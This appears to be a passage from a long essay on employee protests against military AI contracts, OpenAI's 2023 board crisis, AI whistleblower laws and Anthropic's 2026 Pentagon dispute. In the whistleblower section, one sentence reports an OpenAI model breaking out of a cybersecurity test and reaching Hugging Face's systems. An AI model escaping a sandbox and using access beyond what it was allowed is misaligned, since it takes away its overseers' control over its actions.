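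The partnership grew in the following years. In 2020 Hanwha Systems signed a three-year research agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI that would give the school's students preference for jobs and internships, according to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. In July 2025 KAIST was among more than ten partners in a Hanwha agreement on "self-reliance in defense AI technology", as described in The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*. Hanwha Systems also helped set up a research centre for AI in electronic warfare on KAIST's premises, according to Chen's *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center*.

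All of this is compatible with a promise that covered only weapons without meaningful human control, so it does not show that KAIST broke its word. The grade is a marginal "changed terms", because KAIST accepted a public limit that did not visibly change any of its work. The boycott clearly caused the assurance. It may also have discouraged other universities from similar projects, as some signatories hoped, though that kind of effect is hard to detect.

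In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, turned the same demand into a general pledge. More than 160 organisations and about 2,400 individuals, including Google DeepMind and its three founders, promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. As with the Star Wars pledge, most signers gave up nothing, because nobody had asked them to build such a weapon. The pledge also left them free to do a lot of other military work. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder who had signed the pledge, was one of the two executives who announced in 2025 that Google was dropping its weapons exclusion. The two positions are consistent, since a company can sell AI for many kinds of weapon without building one that chooses and kills its own targets.

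### What researchers said they would do

Petitions and pledges record only the people who sign them. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues tried to find out what the wider field thought. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each person saw two of three military uses of AI, chosen at random, and said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on them.

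| Military use | Strongly opposed | Average answer, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Logistics | 6% | 0.5 |

The researchers therefore objected much more to particular uses than to working with the military. This suggests that the KAIST letter's demand had much broader support than the Google letter's demand that the company not build any warfare technology. But 59% supported Google's decision to leave Maven, and only 9% opposed it. Maven fell somewhere between surveillance and weapons, which may be why researchers were less divided over it than its modest technical role would suggest.

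Zhang and colleagues then asked those who opposed a use what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of those who opposed lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on the project, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Of everyone asked about these weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

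Almost any AI laboratory would be in serious trouble if nearly a third of its researchers resigned. At Google, however, about a dozen people resigned over Maven while some 4,000 signed the letter, or roughly three resignations for every thousand signers. The comparison with the survey is rough because Maven was not an autonomous weapon, most Google employees were not machine-learning researchers, and some signers might have left if the company had renewed the contract. The survey also counted people who would only threaten to resign, which is much easier than resigning.

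Still, the real number is probably well below 31%. The question was hypothetical, so nobody had to give up a salary. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and a professor is less likely than an engineer at a technology company to face the choice. Belfield cites a small British survey of past behaviour, in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society. That is a substantial share, but it relies on people's own accounts of why they left and covers every kind of harmful product.

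Machine-learning researchers trusted the American military less than the public did, which limited their influence outside their companies. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the military to develop AI in the public interest at 0.73 on average, while the American public rated it at 1.56. The physicists who fought Sentinel had found allies in suburbs that did not want missiles nearby, but the researchers who objected to Maven were asking for support from a public that trusted the military more than they did, over software that most people would never see.

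## Protests at Microsoft, Amazon and Google that employers resisted, 2018–2025

Google gave in to employee protests over Project Maven about three months after most of its staff learned of the contract. Microsoft and Amazon mostly resisted similar protests, and by 2024 Google was resisting them too.

### Microsoft's headsets for the Army

In November 2018 Microsoft won a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens for American soldiers. HoloLens is a headset that lays computer images over the wearer's view. In February 2019 Microsoft Workers 4 Good, an employee group, published an open letter to chief executive Satya Nadella and president Brad Smith. According to Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019), the employees wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce that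 policy.

The signers objected to weapons development, not to every sale to the military. PC Gamer's *'We did not sign up to develop weapons' say Microsoft employees* quotes them as writing that Microsoft had previously licensed technology to the military but had "never crossed the line into weapons development". They also complained that many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract. Engineers who refuse to build weapons still cannot take back their earlier work on a consumer product that the company later sells to an army.

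More than 50 employees signed at first, and the group later counted over 250, according to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*. That was roughly 0.2% of Microsoft's staff, compared with about 5% at Google. Nadella replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected. He said the decision was about "being a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy", not about what 100 people wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns* (2019). Microsoft had publicly defended military work in October 2018, before it won the contract, so its staff could not complain, as Google's could over Maven, that managers had hidden the policy from them.

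The Army later offered Microsoft a production deal worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. But when soldiers tested the headsets in 2022, some reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress then refused most of the money the Army wanted for buying more, and in 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, a weapons company. The grade is "programme cut or delayed", but the dissenters deserve none of the credit, since they feared the headset would work and had not argued that it would fail.

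### Face recognition at Amazon

Amazon's Rekognition software compares a photograph with a database of faces and returns the most likely matches. In June 2018, a month after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published records of sales to police, Amazon employees sent a letter asking Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, to stop those sales. In October, an anonymous employee wrote that 450 people had signed the letter. Amazon continued to sell the software to police.

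Critics outside the company also produced evidence that the software made dangerous mistakes. The ACLU used it to compare members of Congress with 25,000 police photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the default 80% confidence threshold, when police should use a much higher one. That was a reasonable criticism of the test, but police departments did not have to change the default.

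Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software for one year on 10 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd and amid protests across the United States. IBM had announced two days earlier that it was leaving the business. Amazon said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules, and in 2021 it extended the suspension until further notice.

The grade is "one participant withdrew" because police could still buy face recognition from specialist firms. Amazon's staff deserve only a little of the credit. They had asked for almost the same thing for two years without result, and the company acted when public opinion had changed and a competitor had already acted. Their letter may have made the decision easier by keeping the demand under discussion.

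### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a joint $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google said the contract did not cover sensitive military work related to weapons or intelligence, but its critics pointed out that the customers included the Israel Defense Forces. HR Dive cites a report by The Intercept that two state-owned arms makers had to buy any cloud services they needed from Google and Amazon.

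Opposition grew after Israel invaded Gaza in October 2023. Some employees had not known about the Nimbus contract. Zelda Montes had worked at Google since 2022 but first heard of it about six months before the protests, according to *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’* (Kerr, 2024).

On 16 April 2024 employees sat in at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, for nearly ten hours. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people within two days, according to Alba and Love (2024), whereas the employees who left over Maven had resigned. Participants later put the number fired at about 50, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board*. Google said the protesters had stopped colleagues from working, and Sundar Pichai told staff that the office was no place to fight over politics.

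The grade for Nimbus is "no change". Google and Amazon kept the contract, and they later gained Israeli military business from Microsoft.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sold cloud services to the Israeli military separately from Nimbus. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees named after Microsoft's cloud platform, wanted the sales to stop. In October 2024 the group held a lunchtime vigil at the company's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft had not authorised the event and fired two of the organisers by phone that evening, according to *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024). One of them, Hossam Nasr, continued organising from outside the company.

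In early 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had used AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI in a programme for choosing bombing targets. In April two engineers interrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebration in protest, and Microsoft fired both within days (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft workers say they’ve been fired after 50th anniversary protest*).

Microsoft (2025) responded to its critics on 15 May. It said it had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, and had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. Four days later, an engineer named Joe Lopez shouted at Nadella during a conference speech, and Microsoft fired him. No Azure for Apartheid said the company was blocking internal emails that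 contained words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza", according to OPB's *Microsoft fires employee who interrupted CEO’s speech to protest AI tech* (2025).

On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published a far more specific allegation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls in a segregated part of Azure. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents indicated that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza.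 Others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its products to spy on civilians.

On 15 August Microsoft hired a law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate. Police arrested 20 people at a protest encampment on the campus on 20 August, and on 26 August they removed seven protesters from Smith's office, according to GeekWire. Smith said only two of the seven were current employees. Microsoft fired both and then two more protesters, bringing its dismissals to at least nine in ten months.

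On 25 September, Smith (2025) told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting" and had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The investigators had examined only Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's files. The company confirmed that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and judged this sufficient to act. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that Microsoft confirmed the surveillance.

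The practical effect was small. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, weeks before the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the ministry.

The affair did more damage inside Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the subsidiary's head left in May 2026 after an internal investigation, and that Microsoft put the office under its French managers. By then the ministry had moved much of its computing to Google and Amazon and wanted only a smaller Microsoft contract from the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's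 military use* (2026).

The grade for this case is "one participant withdrew", because the withdrawal covered only one project. The concession was still in place when Microsoft closed its inquiry in mid-2026. Organisers interviewed for KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) were still pressing their remaining demands.

### Protest or published evidence

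The order of events suggests that the Guardian's article influenced Microsoft more than the protests did, although No Azure for Apartheid pointed out to The Verge that Microsoft had acted within a month of the sit-in in Smith's office. Staff had protested for most of a year, and Microsoft had responded with a review that found nothing wrong. It opened a second review nine days after the Guardian's article and eleven days before the sit-in. It then disabled services only for the unit described in the article, whereas the protesters wanted it to end all its work for the Israeli military.

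Smith thanked the Guardian and said the protests were "not necessary in order to get us to pay attention". His statement should carry little weight, because a company that credits a sit-in with influencing it encourages another one. The sequence of events is better evidence.

Google and Amazon staff protested over the same war, and Google dismissed several times as many people as Microsoft did, but neither Google nor Amazon cut off a customer. Nobody had published equally detailed leaked documents about them. They also had dedicated contracts with the Israeli government, while Microsoft supplied the ministry under its standard terms, which prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian's article could therefore show that a customer seemed to be breaking Microsoft's own rule.

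Microsoft also had legal reasons to act. The recordings were in Europe, where the company risked lawsuits and action by regulators. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that European laws might lead to orders restricting such services. Microsoft might have withdrawn after the article even if none of its employees had complained.

Published evidence was probably decisive, but the protests may have contributed. Microsoft began its first review partly because of employees' concerns, and its public denial in May made the August revelations more embarrassing. Some of the Guardian's sources worked at Microsoft, but there is no sign that they belonged to the protest group, and their actions were closer to whistleblowing than to refusal.

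The protesters in Redmond could not have supplied this evidence. The engineers who worked with Unit 8200 every day knew much more, but some of them had served in the unit and presumably saw nothing to protest. Refusal is of little use when only people who approve of the work know what it is for.

### The case for the employers

Nadella's argument about democracy is the employers' most principled one. Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but a company that let a group of 250 engineers veto contracts would give power over national defence to people whom voters cannot remove. The argument is weaker for Nimbus and Unit 8200, because the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded had no vote in Israeli elections.

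Employers also have to consider employees who disagree with the protesters. Smith said that Microsoft was talking to internal groups aligned with Israelis and with Palestinians, and that occupations distracted from "the real dialogue". He accused the protesters in his office of blocking people from entering and hiding phones as listening devices, which few employers would tolerate.

The workers replied that orderly methods had failed. The HoloLens letter changed nothing, and Microsoft fired the organisers of a vigil as quickly as it fired people who shouted at executives. They could add that Microsoft's managers had been wrong in May, or at least had not looked hard enough.

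Privacy is a harder problem for both sides. Smith argued that customers can rely on Microsoft because it doesn't read their files, and hospitals and banks would probably leave if it did. But that policy also kept the company from checking whether the military was following its terms.

Microsoft later gave staff an anonymous channel for reporting customer uses of its technology that may violate company policy, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The channel could have helped an engineer who suspected what Unit 8200 was storing, but not the HoloLens signers, who objected to the policy itself.

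### What had changed since 2018

By 2024 technology workers were easier to replace. In early 2023 Google's parent company announced about 12,000 job cuts, Microsoft 10,000 and Amazon 27,000. An engineer who lost a job over a protest could no longer count on quickly finding a similar job.

Protest also became rarer and riskier. Reis (2025) notes in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened, and In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, though sympathetic to the protesters, calls them a small fraction of the workforce. Some 4,000 people had signed the Maven letter and suffered little for it. The later campaigns relied on dozens of people who were willing to be arrested, few enough for a company to dismiss without slowing its work.

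Employers had also made it harder for protesters to recruit other staff. Google, for example, had closed staff mailing lists. In December 2019 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, ruled by 3 to 1 that employers could bar staff from organising on work email. Google had asked for this change, according to The Verge's *Labor board rolls back employee email rights after Google recommendation* (2019).

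American law gives protesters little protection against dismissal. Most private employers can fire people for any reason that no law forbids. The National Labor Relations Act bars them from punishing employees, unionized or not, for acting together to improve their working conditions. That clearly covers a petition about pay or safety, but a petition about what an army does with the product has a much weaker claim to protection, because the signers' own conditions would be the same if the company sold to someone else. The Supreme Court read the protection broadly in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), but said that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees to be protected.

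The form of a protest also affects whether the law protects it. The Court decided in 1939 that an employer could fire workers who had occupied its factory, even though the employer had broken labour law. When the Google employees who sat in over Nimbus complained to the board of unlawful retaliation, two things weakened their case: they had protested about a customer, and they had refused to leave the building.

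Even protesters with a better case can wait a long time. In December 2020, about a year after Google fired the activists Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, the US labor board accused the company of firing them illegally, according to Abril (2020). SpaceX fired engineers in 2022 after they criticised Elon Musk's behaviour in an open letter. The board took up their case in 2024, but SpaceX sued and an appeals court paused the proceedings. In February 2026 the board dropped the case because it no longer considered SpaceX to be under its authority, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX*. The company's workers now come under a different law, which lacks equivalent protection for collective protest.

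## OpenAI's staff revolt of 2023 and the safety departures of 2024

Microsoft and Google could dismiss their protesters because there were only dozens of them. At OpenAI, nearly the whole staff threatened to leave in November 2023, and within five days they had won. They wanted to reverse a decision by the board responsible for overseeing dangerous work, and were not objecting to the work itself.

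A non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors had a duty to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, even if investors lost money. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

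Executives and investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. When they failed, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that by the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them. Fortune (2023) reported that one signer was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier and now regretted it.

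The signers told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". According to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they demanded that the directors appoint two new independent directors, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. The directors gave way late on Tuesday. Three of the four who had removed Altman left the board, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Bret Taylor, one of the two people the staff had suggested, became chair. Altman had to accept an outside investigation and did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

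### Why the threat worked

OpenAI could not have replaced 97% of its staff. It would still have owned its models, but almost nobody would have been left to run or improve them. By contrast, about a dozen people had resigned from Google over Project Maven.

The signers also risked little by threatening to leave. Their letter said that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees", and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay. They could expect to do much the same work for the same boss, whereas people who resign in protest usually have to look for another job. In the end, none of the signers had to take the Microsoft jobs.

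Microsoft's offer also weakened the directors' position because, if they had held out, the staff would probably have continued their work at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could supervise them. The directors could therefore lose control of the work whether they accepted the demand or refused it.

Many employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and the sale looked likely to collapse if Altman didn't return. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in a 2024 interview that staff had heard the company would be destroyed unless he came back. Some of the 747 people who signed may therefore have done so to protect their savings, or to avoid being among the few who hadn't signed, and not because they had weighed the board's reasons and rejected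 them.

OpenAI's directors could meet the staff's main demand, Altman's reinstatement, with one vote, and everyone could see whether they had done it. Google's staff, by contrast, had asked for a permanent policy against warfare technology, which managers could interpret narrowly and later abandon.

The employees' mass threat to quit was probably decisive, although investors also took their side and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers. Investors had no vote on the non-profit's board, and without the staff, Microsoft would have gained only two executives and a few loyal colleagues.

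### A check on the board

The revolt may not have overturned a decision about safety. Fortune cited anonymous sources who said that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to reduce possible harm to the public. But the law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that the directors had removed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of worries about safety or the pace of development.

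Still, the board's strongest means of control was its power to remove the chief executive, and the staff had shown that the board could not use that power against their will. A board that wanted to halt a dangerous but profitable model would have to expect the same threat from staff. Employees can use their leverage to protect a risky programme as easily as to restrain it, and those who own shares have a financial reason to protect it.

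The directors had also made a poor case. The signers complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its accusations. They were also angry that it had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This could well be true of a charity that exists to make AI safe for everyone, but saying so was a bad way to win over people who had spent years building the company. If the directors had been able to describe a specific danger, more of the staff might have supported them.

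The grade is "no change" because the staff wanted OpenAI's work to continue as before, and it did. Their victory has lasted, with Altman still running the company three years later.

### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. William Saunders, who worked on the team, wrote that it was preparing for systems smarter than the people supervising them, which nobody yet knew how to control.

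Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Sutskever left on friendly terms, but Leike posted his reasons on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, before the end of the month.

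Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. On 28 May OpenAI's board created a safety and security committee that included Altman. The company did not restore the team or announce that anyone else would get the share of computing power promised to the team, so the grade is "no change".

Leike was one of the best-known researchers in his field, but he had little leverage over OpenAI's products. The staff who threatened to leave in 2023 included the people who built and ran those products. Leike's team worked mainly on a future problem, and by his account the company was already giving that work too little support. Managers who think a team's work can wait can also do without the team for a while, and its members' departure may even make the work easier to postpone.

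### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

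Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May, the day Leike posted his reasons for leaving. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman and other executives. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements.

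Kokotajlo had no more leverage over OpenAI's products than Leike had, but dropping the clause did the company very little harm, while keeping it would have done a lot. Every employee with shares now knew that OpenAI could threaten to take them away, and a company that pays people partly in shares needs them to believe the shares are theirs. Sayidali and colleagues credit the media coverage and note that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. He and Piper share most of the credit. His refusal gave the story a person who had risked his money, and the documents made the terms hard to deny.

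This rates at most "changed terms" on the outcome scale, because OpenAI changed what former staff could say about its work but accepted no new limit on the work itself.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). The four still at OpenAI all signed anonymously, although 747 of their colleagues had threatened the board seven months earlier.

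The signers argued that AI companies know much more about their systems' risks than they have to tell anyone. As long as governments lack effective oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. **No gagging.** A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former staff could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation, with a verifiable guarantee of anonymity.
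3. **Open criticism.** They could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. **Disclosure as a last resort.** A company would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The last request depends on the distinction between trade secrets and confidential information, which Saunders, one of the signers, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets are details that would help a competitor copy a system. Confidential information is a much wider category that includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no commercial advantage. The signers wanted to be free to disclose some of this wider category.

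This is also the hardest request for a company to accept. An employee would have to judge whether the other processes had failed and whether a document contained a trade secret, and could not undo a mistake. Managers might also stop writing down their doubts if they expected the press to publish them. The signers partly met this objection by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed.

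### What companies and lawmakers have accepted

Companies have moved furthest on the first request. Besides OpenAI's retreat, Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses existed. OpenAI also published a policy on raising concerns that month and set up a hotline. But a company can rewrite its policy, as Google did with its weapons pledge, so the other protections the signers asked for depend mostly on law.

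California passed the first such law for frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. An older California law bars retaliation against employees who report illegal conduct, so it protects any employee who reports a breach of these rules to the authorities.

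SB 53 gives additional protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if it breaks no law. According to the text on FindLaw, they can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or another covered employee with power to investigate. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group of covered employees.

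SB 53 sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, and that employees can rarely calculate such numbers for a new technology. The institute also criticises the law for leaving out contractors, who often do the safety testing, and for capping the state fine for retaliation at $10,000. In January 2026 it could identify only two developers large enough for the law to cover, OpenAI and xAI.

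SB 53 is stronger on procedure. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. This meets part of the second request. An employee who sues over retaliation need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

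That rule matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for complaining about the safety of its Grok chatbot, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. He sued in California in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job.

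A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect more people, covering contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May, and it went to committee. It would protect people who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. People who suffered retaliation would be entitled to reinstatement and double their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

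Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this could have called it a substantial and specific danger, but would have struggled to show that it threatened 50 people or $1 billion.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. They had not become law by mid-October, when the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the bill. Another proposal could weaken existing protection. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the override covered SB 53, staff would have to rely on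 whatever Congress put in its place.

The European Union office that enforces the AI Act opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors and former staff. It also protects some public disclosures, if official reports bring no adequate response or the public is in imminent danger. Of these laws, the directive comes closest to meeting the fourth request. But it covers only breaches of EU law, and a European court can do little for an engineer dismissed in San Francisco.

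| What the employee does | SB 53 and older California law | Federal bill, not passed | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a breach of AI law to the authorities | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Reports a grave danger that breaks no law | Covered employees only, above the threshold | Protected if the company failed to respond properly | Generally not protected |
| Makes the same report as a contractor | Generally not protected | Protected | Protected for breaches of law |
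| Tells the press or the public | Not protected | Not protected | Protected for breaches, in limited circumstances |
| Declines lawful work because it is dangerous | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The 2024 dissenters deserve some credit for this legislation. The advisers' report that shaped SB 53 cited the "Right to Warn" letter. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) justified the federal bill by citing AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which Kokotajlo's refusal had made famous.

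Yet none of it would have helped Leike, who took his complaint about priorities straight to the public, and it would do little for someone who stays in the job and refuses a dangerous task. California's older law protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but training a dangerous model is not in itself illegal. The law would probably protect an employee who refused to write a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, since SB 53 prohibits large developers from making such statements.

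Suppose an engineer warns the attorney general that a planned model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and also refuses to work on it. The company can't legally fire the engineer for the warning, but it can for the refusal. If the case reached court, the refusal would give the company the independent reason it needed to show that it would have fired the engineer even without the warning.

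## The dispute over Pentagon AI contracts in 2026

The engineers who protested over Maven, HoloLens and Nimbus tried to make their employers turn down military work. In February 2026 Anthropic itself refused a Pentagon demand, and the government set out to punish the company. Staff at OpenAI and Google then urged their managers to refuse too.

### What the companies had already agreed to

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The details stayed secret until The Intercept, a news site, sued for them and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies promised to build prototype tools for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

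The contracts covered more than software. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions, threats and plans. In return, the companies would advise it on AI strategy, train its staff and rehearse hypothetical crises with its officials. They would also forecast the dangers of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest.

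All four contracts listed "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the companies would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits the companies later said they had set. "Autonomous systems" could also cover unarmed drones, so the phrase doesn't prove that Anthropic had agreed to build the weapons it later objected to. But the contracts show that Anthropic was willing to supply the military, though it objected to particular uses.

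### Anthropic's two red lines

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The military could then use a model for anything the law allowed, whatever the company's own rules said. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new wording. These dates come from a later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

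Amodei refused on 26 February. He said the Pentagon's latest draft had "made virtually no progress" on either red line, Fortune (2026) reported. He gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department.

Amodei argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically assemble millions of them into profiles of individual people, which used to take far too much work.

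Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about feasibility. He wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were "simply not reliable enough". David Parnas had made a similar objection to the Star Wars missile defence software, though he did not expect research to solve the problem. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon improve reliability, but it had not accepted. Better models would eventually remove his objection to the weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

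According to Amodei, the Pentagon had made three threats. It might remove Claude, Anthropic's model, from its systems. It might label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep adversaries from sabotaging military equipment. Or it might force Anthropic to drop its safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to fill defence orders. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

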